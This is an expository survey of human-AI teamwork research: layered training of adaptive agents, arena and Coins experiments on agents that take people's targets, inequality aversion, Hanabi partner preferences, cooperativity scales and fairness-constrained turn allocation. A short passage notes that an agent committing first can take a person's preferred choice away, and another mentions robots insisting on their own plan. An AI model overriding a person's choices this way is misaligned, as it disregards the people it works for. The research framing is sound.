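People change how they play after seeing what an agent does, so an agent that treats their behaviour as fixed may plan for behaviour that has since changed. Training two adaptive agents together might address this, but they tend to develop habits that other partners don't share. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 18.75% of games with unfamiliar partners.

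NestRL avoids this by training in layers. The researchers first write simple partners with fixed behaviour, then train a second group to adapt to them. They freeze this second group and train the final agent with it. The frozen partners still adapt to what the agent does within a game, but they cannot develop a private code with it.

The test was a cooking game with three possible salads. Each player supplied one ingredient, so both had to settle on the same recipe without talking. Twenty-five people played two rounds of five games with the NestRL agent and two rounds with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. Teams completed the salad in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Success with NestRL rose during a round as the two players got used to each other, while success with PACE stayed flat. Participants also felt less time pressure with NestRL and rated it more adaptive,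 4.42 against 2.56. They rated it higher for taking the initiative too, but that difference was not significant.

The two agents in the study with people differed in more than their layered training, so the study can't isolate the effect of that training. In simulations, PACE's success rate with adaptive partners rose from 56% to 83% when Biswas and colleagues trained it in layers, which suggests that the training matters.

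In those simulations, the NestRL agent often succeeded by leading. It committed to a recipe first in about 80% of games, and its partner then adopted the same recipe 84% of the time. This is harmless if both players value all three salads equally, but if a person wanted a particular salad, the agent could take that choice away from them by committing first. Biswas and colleagues leave such mixed-motive tasks for future work.

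### The best plan for this team

In the notation used earlier, the best plan for an ideal team is the pair of actions a_h and a_r with the highest J(a_h, a_r). But the agent controls only a_r, so the best plan for the actual team is the a_r with the highest expected J, given how this person is likely to respond.

The two can differ in the sofa example. Let p be the probability that the person does their part of the second move after the robot tilts the sofa, and suppose the move earns nothing if they don't. Tilting is worth 4 + 8p points on average, while going straight ahead always earns 7. The robot should tilt the sofa only if p is greater than 3/8. If p is 1/4, tilting is worth only 6 points on average, so going straight ahead, the person's short-sighted choice, is the best this team can do for now.

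The person may also learn. Suppose one attempt at tilting raises p from 1/4 to 3/4 for the next sofa. The team loses a point on average the first time, but then earns 10 points instead of 7. An agent that always plans around the person's present ability would never accept the first loss for the later gain. Some agents therefore try to guide people towards the better plan, and some robots estimate how willing a person is to comply before insisting on their own plan. This can also backfire, because p will fall if the person thinks the robot is working against them and stops helping.

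## When the person and the agent want the same thing

Mayer and colleagues varied how far an agent in the arena game gave way when it and a person could both go for the same target. Their first experiment had 287 participants, who each earned $5 whatever they scored. Targets were worth between 0 and 15 points, and low values were more common than high ones.

Whether the arena held at most five targets or at most fifteen, the game replaced a caught target only when that target would have reached the edge. Catching targets faster didn't increase the supply, so every target the agent caught was one fewer for the person.

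Each person played with two of five agents, with one three-minute round per agent when targets were few and another when they were plentiful. The agents changed colour between conditions so that people would judge them afresh. After each pair of rounds, people rated both agents, chose the one they preferred to play with and explained their choice.

### How the five agents chose targets

All five agents used the same search method. Each worked out every sequence of up to three targets it could catch, added up the points and picked the sequence with the highest total. Later catches counted for less, because new targets might appear in the meantime. An agent abandoned its current plan only for one worth at least 20% more. In pilot tests, people found the agents erratic when this threshold was lower and rigid when it was higher.

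The agents differed in what they fed into this search:

- Ignorant, the agent with the most steals, has no information about which target the person has clicked on, so it considers all of them.
- Omit leaves out the person's target and any others the person will catch on the way to it. It updates this list whenever the person clicks on something else.
- Divide follows Omit's rule and also keeps out of the person's half of the arena. The boundary moves as the person moves.
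- Delay follows Omit's rule but pauses before choosing each new target, for about as long as the person has recently been taking to choose.
- Bottom-Feeder follows Omit's rule but reverses the point values, so it goes for the least valuable targets available.

Omit gives the person first claim on any target. If the person clicks on a target the agent is already heading for, the agent turns away. One participant wrote that Omit "felt less like competition and more like a fellow teammate".

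### Scores and preferences

When targets were few, Ignorant's teams scored highest, with Omit's close behind. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored slightly more than Ignorant's, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. In both conditions, Ignorant collected the most points of any agent, and people collected the fewest when teamed with it.

The table shows how often people chose each agent over whichever other agent they had played with.

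| Agent | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Feeder | 67% | 44% |
| Omit | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | 49% | 68% |
| Ignorant | 20% | 23% |

With few targets, Omit beat Ignorant by 82% to 18%. Five agents make ten possible pairs, so if Mayer and colleagues spread participants evenly, only about 29 people judged each pair, which is a small number for any single result. But they also report that Ignorant lost to all four other agents in both conditions, by at least 71% to 29% each time.

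People said they understood Ignorant's intentions about as well as those of the other agents, so confusion does not explain why they disliked it. When there were few targets, they also rated it as competent as Divide and Delay. But people judge a partner's warmth, or how well-intentioned it seems, separately from its competence. In their written comments, they mostly described Ignorant as a poor teammate. One said that it "felt like it was competing against me" and kept changing direction to chase the highest-value targets.

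People also didn't always prefer the agent that let them score most. With few targets, they scored highest with Delay but preferred Omit to Delay by 77% to 23%. Bottom-Feeder did well in this condition, perhaps because it left all the valuable targets to the person. With fifteen targets, there was little reason to chase the low-value ones, and people rated Bottom-Feeder less competent than any other agent.

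### What predicted people's choices

To find out what drove these preferences, Mayer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the choices. For two agents X and Y, it has the form

log(P(X) / P(Y)) = b₀ + b₁(X₁ − Y₁) + b₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

P(X) is the probability that a person chooses X, and X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values on the first measure, such as the number of steals. A negative weight b₁ means people tend to avoid the agent with the higher value. The constant b₀ allows for a general preference for whichever agent came first.

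The table gives the weight for each measure, with its Bayes factor in brackets. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a model with an effect and a model without one. Mayer and colleagues treat values above 10 as strong evidence of an effect and values between 3 and 10 as moderate. A value near 1 means the data fit both models about equally well.

| Measure | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
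|---|---|---|
| Steals by the agent | −0.745 (8,102) | −0.201 (2.5) |
| Gap between the two scores | −0.300 (7.1) | −0.468 (272) |
| Person's score | 0.258 (1.2) | 0.131 (1.3) |
| Agent's score | 0.325 (1.4) | 0.058 (0.8) |
| Crossings of the players' paths | −0.047 (1.0) | 0.004 (0.6) |

Steals had the clearest effect when targets were few, and the gap between the scores had the clearest effect when targets were plentiful. The two measures overlap. If the agent takes a 10-point target that the person would otherwise have caught, the person loses 10 points and the agent gains 10, so the gap shifts by 20. Steals also varied with the type of agent, because only Ignorant planned to catch targets the person was already pursuing. Some of the effect attributed to steals may therefore reflect other things people disliked about Ignorant.

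These measures predicted 62% of choices correctly in each condition, compared with about 50% for guessing. A similar model based on people's ratings predicted 84% of choices correctly with few targets and 81% with many. With few targets, the best predictors were agreement that "the bot and I were a team" and that the two had a similar playing style, while ratings of competence had no clear effect. However, people rated the agents just before choosing between them, so somebody who already had a favourite could easily have rated it higher on everything, which makes the model's higher accuracy less impressive.

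### Disliking an unequal score

Mayer and colleagues interpret the effect of the score gap as inequality aversion, a dislike of getting more or less than somebody else. The standard formula comes from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. For two people, it gives the value of an outcome to one of them as

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0),

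where x is their own payoff and y is the other person's. The number α measures how much they dislike being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, since earlier experiments had found that people mind being behind more than being ahead.

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined results from 40 articles and arrived at averages of 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β. We can apply these to the three-target arena example, treating points as payoffs. Under the 24-point plan, the person scores 6 and the agent scores 18, so

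U = 6 − 0.467 × 12 ≈ 0.4.

Under the 18-point plan, the person scores 10 and the agent scores 8, so the plan is worth 10 − 0.331 × 2, or about 9.3, to the person. The person's dislike of inequality more than doubles the 4-point advantage this plan already had for them.

The same dislike can create a conflict even when pay does not. Suppose each player earns half the team total, so the 24-point plan pays the person 12 and the 18-point plan pays 9. If the person also dislikes gaps in the displayed scores at the average rates, the 24-point plan is worth about 6.4 to them and the 18-point plan about 8.3, so they prefer the 18-point plan even though it pays both players less. With β fixed at its average, they prefer it whenever α is above about 0.31.

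Someone who dislikes being behind may even pay to reduce the other player's earnings. According to Fehr and Schmidt, a person who is behind will give up one dollar if this costs the other player at least (1 + α)/α dollars, or about $3.14 at the average α. In the arena, such a person might waste a little of their own time to get in the agent's way.

However, the formula was designed for money, and everyone in the arena experiment received the same $5. The formula also gives the person's own payoff a weight of 1, but Mayer and colleagues found no clear effect of the person's own score. This may be because a person's score and the gap tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

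Mayer and colleagues also report that people minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it, as Fehr and Schmidt's assumption would suggest. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that people minded the gap at all, because their model treated a 10-point lead and a 10-point deficit as the same gap, and they inferred the difference from a plot of average scores. The assumption often fails in other research. Nunnari and Pozzi found that α was greater than β in only 57 of 140 pairs of estimates.

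### Whether it matters that the other player is a machine

People might not compare themselves with a machine as they would with another person. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested this with 899 people who each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money. Some had a human partner and the rest had a machine. Depending on the group, people with a machine partner learned that the machine's earnings would go to its programmer, an uninvolved person, the machine itself or nobody, or learned nothing about the earnings.

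Fehr and Schmidt's α, which measures how much people dislike being behind, was 0.07 with a human partner and between −0.04 and 0.12 with a machine. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike being behind regardless of the partner. But all these values are close to zero and well below the average of 0.467. They are better evidence that people felt similarly about being behind a human or a machine than that they minded it much.

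The kind of partner mattered more when people were ahead. β was 0.35 with a human partner, about 0.25 with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and roughly zero when no person benefited or when people had no information. That fits the arena results, where people minded outscoring the agent less than trailing it. The agent there had no use for points, and nobody lost money when it scored less.

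Some people enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out of their model. In the money experiment, von Schenk and colleagues classified 11% of people with a human partner as strongly preferring to be ahead, compared with 55% of people with a machine partner whose earnings went to nobody. An agent that aims for equal scores would not satisfy these people.

### Why giving way cost the team so little

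When an agent takes a target that the person was going to catch, the team benefits only if the agent saves time or prevents a miss. The team also loses whatever else the agent could have caught in that time.

Suppose both players can reach a target worth 10 points. The agent could instead catch one worth q points, which the person cannot reach. If the agent takes the 10-point target, the team scores 10 and the person's trip is wasted. If the agent leaves that target to the person, who catches it with probability p, the team scores q + 10p on average. When p is 0.9, leaving it is better for the team as long as q is greater than 1.

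An agent that gives way can usually find something else worth more than a point when there are fifteen targets in the arena, but when there are only five, there may be nothing else within reach, and the team then loses one point on average. This would explain why Omit's teams scored slightly less than Ignorant's when there were few targets and no less when there were many. The chance of a catch was probably high in the real game too, because people only had to click on a target and the game steered them along the best path.

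Scarcity also makes a steal worse for the person. Somebody who loses a target in a full arena can quickly click on another, but in a sparse one they may have to wait for a replacement, which the agent may also get to first. Mayer and colleagues suggest that steals mattered more with few targets because the players had more opportunity to compete.

However, people chose Ignorant only slightly more often when targets were plentiful than when they were scarce. Plentiful targets may reduce the harm of each steal without making people like an agent that far outscores them.

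### When people had money riding on the team score

Because pay in the first experiment was fixed, people could choose a pleasant partner without worrying about the score. Mayer and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 93 new participants and offered a $2 bonus to people whose total team score across the four rounds ranked in the top half of their experimental condition. They also varied whether people rated the agents before or after choosing between them, in case the rating questions had drawn attention to teamwork.

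Whether people answered the questions before or after choosing an agent made no meaningful difference to which measures predicted their choices. However, those who answered the questions first tended to slightly favour the first agent they had played with, while those who chose immediately tended to slightly favour the second.

The bonus coincided with a shift towards Omit. Across both conditions, people chose it 74% of the time, up from 64% in the first experiment, while Divide fell from 59% to 42%. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the money encouraged people to pick an agent that was considerate and scored well. Ignorant rose from 22% to 31%, but this isn't clear evidence of a real change. With 93 participants, there would have been only about 74 comparisons involving Ignorant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase.

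The bonus was also a weak test of whether people would give up money to avoid Ignorant. It depended on how well they played in the assigned rounds, and their choice of agent did not determine whom they played with next. They could therefore work hard for the bonus with both agents and then name the more agreeable one without losing any money. A stronger test would tell people how much each agent's teams usually earn, then let them choose a partner for another paid round.

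### An agent that plans for both players

Ignorant's teams did best when there were few targets, but Ignorant was not trying to maximise the team score. Its search counted only the points it would collect itself, and it could not work out when taking a target would waste the person's time. None of the other agents maximised the team score either. Omit, for instance, left the person's target alone even when the person was likely to miss it.

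A true team optimiser would decide case by case. In the 10-point example, it would take the target only if q + 10p were less than 10. With p at 0.9 and a 5-point alternative, Ignorant would take the target and the team optimiser would leave it. If the only alternative were worth nothing, both would take it. The team optimiser would steal less often than Ignorant, and each steal would benefit the team, as when the agent takes A in the item example.

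People might accept steals like these if they could see the benefit, or they might resent them just as much, because the target still disappears and the agent's score still goes up. The experiments cannot show which, because no participant played with an agent that took targets only when the team stood to gain.

People also had little time to learn an agent's habits in three-minute rounds. The agents followed fixed rules because Mayer and colleagues wanted the game to run in participants' web browsers, which made it difficult to use agents trained by reward. With more practice, a person might learn to leave certain targets to a fast agent and spend the time elsewhere, and so lose fewer targets to it even if its rules stayed the same.

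## How a person comes to see the agent as a competitor

The arena participant who felt that Ignorant was competing against them could only guess its aim from its movements. Ignorant's rules did not depend on which target the participant had clicked.

In a simple account, a person guesses whether the agent is a competitor by seeing what it does, inferring what it is trying to achieve, and judging whether that helps or harms their own goal. People probably do this quickly and without noticing, but each step can go wrong in a different way.

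### From an action to a goal

Psychologists often model the inference as reasoning backwards. The observer considers how likely the action would be under each goal the agent might have, and favours the goals that make it likely. For two possible goals, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(action | team goal) / P(action | selfish goal),

where the odds compare the chance that the agent is working for the team with the chance that it only wants points for itself.

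In the three-target arena example, the agent sets off for A. An agent maximizing the team total would make this move, because the 24-point plan gives it A and C. A selfish agent would too, because A and C are the most it can collect. The fraction is therefore about 1, and a person who understands the plan learns almost nothing about the agent's goal from this move.

Somebody who has overlooked the 24-point plan will interpret the move differently. They were going to catch A themselves, so they can't see how the agent adds to the team total by going there. Suppose they think a team-minded agent would make this move with probability 0.1 and a selfish one with probability 0.9. If they start out 90% sure the agent is on their side, one such move lowers that to 50%, and a second makes them 90% sure it is selfish.

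A person can therefore mistake a difference in planning capacity for a difference in goals. The agent can correct this impression only by making moves that a selfish agent would avoid, such as leaving a 10-point target for the person and taking one worth 5.

### Whether the goal helps or harms

The social psychologist Morton Deutsch set out a theory of goal interdependence in 1949. Two people's goals are positively interdependent if each can succeed only when the other does, like two rowers in one boat. They are negatively interdependent if one can succeed only when the other fails, as in a chess match. If neither person's success affects the other's, as with two swimmers training in separate lanes, their goals are independent.

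Most situations mix cooperation and competition. Deutsch gave the example of a basketball team whose players all want to win the game but also compete to be the team's star. A person in the arena can be in the same position, because they share the team score with the agent but only one of them can catch A.

Deutsch expected people under positive interdependence to accept someone else's action as a substitute for their own, to like that person more, and to be more open to their influence. He expected negative interdependence to have the opposite effects. If the agent catches A, a person who cares only about the team score can treat A as caught, but a person who wanted to catch it themselves has lost that chance and may also stop listening to the agent's suggestions.

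### Warmth, competence and competition

Susan Fiske and three colleagues proposed the stereotype content model in 2002 to explain how people judge social groups, mainly on warmth and competence. According to the model, people see a group as less warm because they think it competes with their own, and as more competent because they think it has high status. Americans tend to rate rich people as competent but cold, for example, and elderly people as warm but less competent. The evidence linking status to competence is stronger than the evidence linking competition to warmth.

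An agent that plays well and takes the person's targets would seem to belong with the groups that people see as competent but cold. *Out of sync* (2026), a study of student teams with an AI teammate, cites recent findings that people commonly see AI teammates this way. But a low warmth rating doesn't prove that people see the agent as a competitor, because they may also rate a machine as cold when they doubt that it has any intentions towards them.

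### The Coins experiments

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, tested whether these judgements predict which agents people want to play with. They used Coins, a mixed-motive game in which two players of different colours collect coins of either colour in a small room. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player always gains by taking the nearest coin, but the pair does best if each player collects only their own colour.

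The researchers trained the agents through self-play and varied two things:

- Selfish agents cared only about their own reward, while prosocial agents aimed for an equal split between their own reward and the other player's.
- Steady agents always made the move they had chosen. With clumsy agents, the program replaced each chosen move with probability 0.5.

Selfish agents quickly learned to collect every coin they could, and their joint score stayed around zero, as expected from the payoffs. A coin in the player's own colour adds 1 point to the joint score, and a coin in the other colour subtracts 1. Prosocial agents learned more slowly but came to leave the other player's coins alone, which raised the joint score.

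In the first experiment, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games with the four resulting agents and earned 10 cents a point. After every game they rated the agent on five-point scales. Ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned" made up the warmth score, and ratings for "competent" and "intelligent" made up the competence score. After every second game they said which of the last two agents they preferred.

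People rated prosocial agents as much warmer than selfish ones and steady agents as more competent than clumsy ones, though the difference in competence was smaller. They preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish agents. Some felt guilty about taking coins from a prosocial agent, while one wrote of a selfish agent, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character". This person also complained that both players could have gained by collecting their own colours, and so was judging the agent against a cooperative plan it had not followed.

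A second experiment with 99 people added 2 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose points. McKee and colleagues say that this preserves the dilemma, but the selfish agent no longer lowers its partner's score by taking a coin in the partner's colour. It only removes a coin the partner might have collected, much like a steal in the arena. People's preferences followed the same pattern as before.

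### Choosing whether to play again

People's stated preferences may differ from their choices. In the third experiment, 301 people each played one game with one agent, again with the added points. They rated the agent and then chose whether to play the next game with it or alone. Their choice took effect in the next game, so this experiment is closer to a real choice of partner than the arena experiments are.

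In all three experiments, McKee and colleagues compared three models for predicting what people would choose. The table gives each model's AIC, a measure of fit that penalises a model for using more information. Lower values are better, and only values in the same column are comparable.

| Information used | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person met | 1,661.9 | 1,608.7 | 372.5 |
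| The person's score | 1,697.2 | 2,049.4 | 390.5 |
| Warmth and competence ratings | 1,611.2 | 1,510.4 | 356.2 |

The ratings gave the best predictions every time, and they still improved the predictions after accounting for the person's score. In the third experiment, each extra point on the warmth rating roughly doubled the odds that a person would play with the agent again. The ratings were also better predictors than which agent the person had played with, perhaps because two people can have different games with the same agent.

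As in the arena experiments, though, people gave their ratings shortly before choosing, so the choice may have influenced the ratings. The researchers didn't ask whether people saw the agent as a competitor, so the results fit the stereotype content model but don't test its claim about competition.

Less expectedly, the more competent an agent seemed in the first two experiments, the less people wanted it, after controlling for warmth. In the third, competence made no clear difference. McKee and colleagues leave the reason open. Skill may make a selfish agent more harmful, because it reaches more of the person's coins. Consistent with this, people preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the steady one.

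People may welcome competence more in an agent that is there to help. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants judged an AI that assisted a team lead, and saw it as slightly more of a teammate when it was competent. They saw it as less of a teammate when it was more proactive, and this effect was larger. They described an AI that was both competent and proactive as "dominant and assertive" and as stepping on the team lead's toes.

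### Dislike without a conflict of payoffs

The selfish agents in Coins gained at people's expense, so people who disliked them had understood the situation correctly. People don't have that reason to dislike an agent in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which the players receive one shared score of up to 25. The players build five piles of cards in order. Each can see the other's cards but not their own, and they can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number.

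Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, asked 29 people to play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned from rewards, using a method designed to help it play with unfamiliar partners.

The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, found it more reliable and thought it was the better player. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three rated their preference for SmartBot as strongly as possible. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

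Participants complained mostly about moves that made no sense to them. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers worked, another participant called SmartBot, the rule-based agent, dumb but workable. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players often share conventions about what a hint implies, and an agent that learned without people may not follow them.

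With only 29 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in scores. The two agents also differed in many ways, so the result doesn't show that people dislike learned agents in general. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 241 people played Hanabi with a wider range of agents. It also found that the final score predicted people's preferences only weakly. Better predictors included how varied an agent's actions were and how often it made plainly good or bad moves, such as discarding a card when the information it had showed that the card was playable.

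### "It works against me" and "I cannot read it"

A person can feel that an agent is competing with them without finding it hard to understand, and the reverse also happens. Participants in the arena found the Ignorant agent about as easy to understand as the other agents, but one participant still felt that it was competing with them. In Hanabi, participants shared every point with the Other-Play agent but couldn't make sense of its moves.

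An explanation is more likely to help with the second complaint. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were twice as likely to comply with a route planner for drones when they could see the reason for a proposed route change. The researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory expected people to trust an AI Hanabi partner more if it could explain a strange move afterwards, but they had not yet tested this. With a selfish agent in Coins, a clear explanation might only confirm what the person suspected.

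People who can't follow an agent's moves may also come to see it as a competitor. When they lose a target to it, a hostile goal is an easy explanation. In Hanabi, people had little reason to suspect a hostile goal, because the agent had nothing to gain by hurting the team, so they concluded that it was playing badly. The same puzzling behaviour might well look like rivalry in the arena, but none of these experiments combined a hard-to-follow agent with a contest over targets.

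### Two scales for judging a partner

To find out which complaint a person has, researchers need to ask about each one. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires that cover some of these complaints. People answer both on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how the agent behaved in a single piece of joint work. It builds on the theory of joint activity that Klein and colleagues used, and includes statements that the agent made its goals clear, was predictable and could take in information the person shared. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the relationship between the person and the agent. Three are about the team ("The agent and I were a team"), three about the person's contribution and three about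 the agent's.

The researchers tried the scales in three studies with 409 people altogether:

- 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.
- 182 people recruited online checked facts in articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version did as they wanted but also simplified the text, which they did not want.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated a trip planner, using only the first scale.

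The Hanabi study gives the clearest picture of how well the scales separate good partners from poor ones. These are the average scores:

| | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived Cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: the team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: the partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: one's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

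People rated the learned agent far below the other two partners on both scales. The difference between the human and the rule-based agent was small on the first scale and not significant on the second, and people already knew when they answered whether their partner had been human. The learned agent had also practised with only one partner, so it may simply have played worse with people. People's ratings of their own contribution hardly changed, which suggests that they think of themselves as good teammates whoever they play with.

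No statement on either scale measures rivalry directly. The closest statements are "I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent" and its counterpart about the agent putting aside its goals. In Hanabi, answers to the first were almost unrelated to the rest of the scale, and people felt unsure how to answer the second. Attig and colleagues point out that Hanabi players have the same goal, so they may have had no separate goals to put aside. The statements might work better in the arena, where a player can give up a target.

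The first scale originally had a fifteenth statement, that the agent could recognise when it and the person were approaching the goal differently. The researchers dropped it because it fitted poorly with the others. It would have been useful for cases like the sofa, where only the plans differ.

A low score on these scales could therefore come from an agent that is hostile, hard to understand or useless. A rival agent could score fairly well on the first scale if it was predictable and open about its aims. Measuring perceived competition would require another statement, such as "When the agent did well, I did worse", and one about whether the person understood what the agent was trying to do.

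### Teammate, rival or tool

Attig and colleagues did not use the teaming scale with the drivers because they judged that a trip planner has too little agency to be a teammate. In their view, people can feel they are on a team with a machine only if they see it as pursuing goals, at least to some degree. Presumably they must also see it that way to regard it as a rival.

A sceptic could object that none of these agents is a competitor. Ignorant is a short search program that gains nothing from the points it collects. Calling it a rival or a teammate treats a tool as a person, and can draw attention away from the people who chose its objective. If a navigation app sends a driver on a longer route to relieve congestion, the driver may have a conflict of interest with the road authority and the other drivers, but not with the app.

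The word "teammate" can also raise expectations that the machine won't meet. People may expect a teammate, but not a tool, to keep to the Basic Compact, so they might resent a steal more from an agent introduced as a partner.

Lyons and colleagues, who favour treating some machines as teammates, reply that the difference depends partly on how a person sees the machine. A pilot relies on an autopilot as just another control, but would probably hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman, and would wonder whether the drone would help when needed. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) adds that designers assign some of an agent's roles, while others emerge as people interact with it. People may therefore not treat an agent as an assistant just because it is called one.

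The objection is right about Ignorant, but people's judgements of a machine affect how they use it even when they are mistaken about what it is. Participants in Coins based their decision to play again partly on how warm the agent seemed, and some Hanabi players gave up on working with Other-Play. Even if a designer is sure that the agent is only a tool, they still have to deal with people who stop cooperating with it.

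### When perceived competition is likely

None of these researchers report asking people directly whether the agent's success made them worse off. "Tested" in the table therefore means that an experiment linked the condition to a related judgement, such as warmth or the choice of partner.

| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes something the person is already pursuing, and there is little else to go for | Tested | In the arena, steals predicted which agents people rejected, most clearly when targets were few |
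| The agent finishes well ahead of the person | Tested | Larger score gaps made people less likely to choose an agent in the arena |
| The agent gains at the person's expense | Tested | People rated selfish agents in Coins as much less warm |
| A selfish agent is also skilled | Partly tested | People preferred the clumsy selfish agent in Coins, but the reason is uncertain |
| The agent often takes the initiative | Partly tested | People saw a proactive AI as less of a teammate, which is not the same as a rival |
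| The person has overlooked the plan the agent is following | Conjectured | Follows from the account of how people infer goals |
| The agent is hard to read and the two want the same resource | Conjectured | Hanabi tested an unreadable agent, but without a contested resource |
| The person is an expert at the task | Conjectured | Experts disliked the learned Hanabi agent more, but because of its play |
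| The person can see separate scores for each player | Conjectured | All participants in the arena saw them, so there was no comparison |
| Somebody has introduced the agent as a teammate | Conjectured | People may then expect concessions |

Researchers could test the conjecture about overlooked plans fairly easily. They could show the 24-point plan to only one of two groups, have both groups play the three-target example with the same agent, and then ask both whether the agent was competing with them.

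## Sharing out turns, tasks and resources among several people

In the games described so far, the agent played alongside one person. An agent can also divide turns, jobs or tools among several people. For example, a robot might carry parts to two workers assembling engines. If one worker is faster, the team finishes more engines when the robot serves that worker first. The slower worker then has to wait, and may resent the robot, the colleague or both.

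Suppose only one person can take each turn, and person i adds μᵢ points per turn on average. The team total is highest when the person with the largest μᵢ takes every turn, even if their lead is small. On Pigou's roads, the best plan used both roads because each extra driver slowed the narrow one. If the strongest person doesn't tire, the planner has no such reason to spread out the turns. The others then can't contribute or get practice that might help them catch up.

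### Learning who plays best

An agent usually doesn't know at the start who is best. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler with several slot machines. The gambler doesn't know any machine's average payout and sees only the payout of the one they play. They need to try every machine often enough to find the best one, without wasting too many plays on the rest. Here, people take the place of the machines, and the agent "plays" a person by giving them a turn.

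The usual measure of waste is regret. After T turns, it is

Reg = T·μ* − Σ μ(iₜ),

where μ* is the best person's average score and μ(iₜ) is the average score of whoever took turn t. An agent that gave the best person every turn would have no regret.

A common method is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It gives the next turn to the person with the highest value of

average score so far + 2·√(ln T / nᵢ),

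where nᵢ is the number of turns that person has had and T is the length of the whole task. Scores run from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for somebody who has had few turns, since their average may be misleading, and it shrinks as they play more. (The formula in the paper divides a person's total score by everybody's turns, but the proof uses the average over the person's own turns.)

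### Adding a minimum share

As a task goes on, UCB gives weaker players fewer and fewer turns. Claure and colleagues therefore guarantee each person a minimum share v of the turns, in one of two ways.

The strict method splits the task into blocks of 1/v turns, where v is each person's minimum share, and reserves one turn per block for each person. With two people and a minimum of 25%, each block has four turns. The agent reserves one for each person and uses UCB to assign the other two. The random method uses UCB with probability 1 − Kv, where K is the number of people, and otherwise picks somebody at random. This method meets the minimum only on average, so an unlucky person could wait a long time.

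Suppose Ana scores 240 points in every turn and Ben scores 120, and the agent divides these scores by 300 to bring them between 0 and 1. With the strict method, the turns would work out as follows:

| Length of task | Ben's share, no minimum | Ben's share, 25% minimum | Team points per turn, no minimum | Team points per turn, 25% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 turns | 33% | 33% | 200 | 200 |
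| 300 turns | 16% | 26% | 221 | 209 |
| 3,000 turns | 4% | 25% | 235 | 210 |

In the shortest task, the minimum changes nothing because the uncertainty bonus already gives Ben a third of the turns. In the longest task, Ben hardly plays without the minimum, and applying it lowers the team's score by 25 points per turn. As the task gets longer, this loss approaches 30 points per turn, a quarter of the 120-point gap between the players.

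Claure and colleagues prove that their methods keep regret close to that of ordinary UCB. But they measure this regret against an ideal agent that also respects the minimum, so it doesn't include any reward lost by imposing the minimum.

### The Tetris experiment

Claure and colleagues studied how people respond to a minimum share by pairing up people recruited online to play a cooperative version of Tetris. They asked each pair to get the highest team score they could. In each of 30 turns, the program gave one player control of seven falling pieces while the other watched. The minimum share was 25%, 33% or 50%, depending on the group. The analysis covered 282 of the 290 people recruited and focused on the weaker player in each pair, meaning whoever had performed worse by the end.

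Weaker players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = 0.037). They also trusted it more with a 50% minimum than with 25%, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The overall test across the three groups is weaker than the paper reports, because the F value corresponds to a p of about 0.045, not the printed 0.025.

The minimum did not significantly change how fair weaker players thought the allocation was. Claure and colleagues suggest that the stated goal of a high team score made unequal turns seem appropriate to some of these players. One participant thought the other player was much better and so "deserved to play more pieces than myself". Another said that giving the more competent player extra turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

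The 25% group showed some sign of this. Weaker players there rated the allocation's fairness to themselves at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 4.82 for stronger players. The researchers chose to make this comparison only after noticing a difference in the responses, so it needs repeating.

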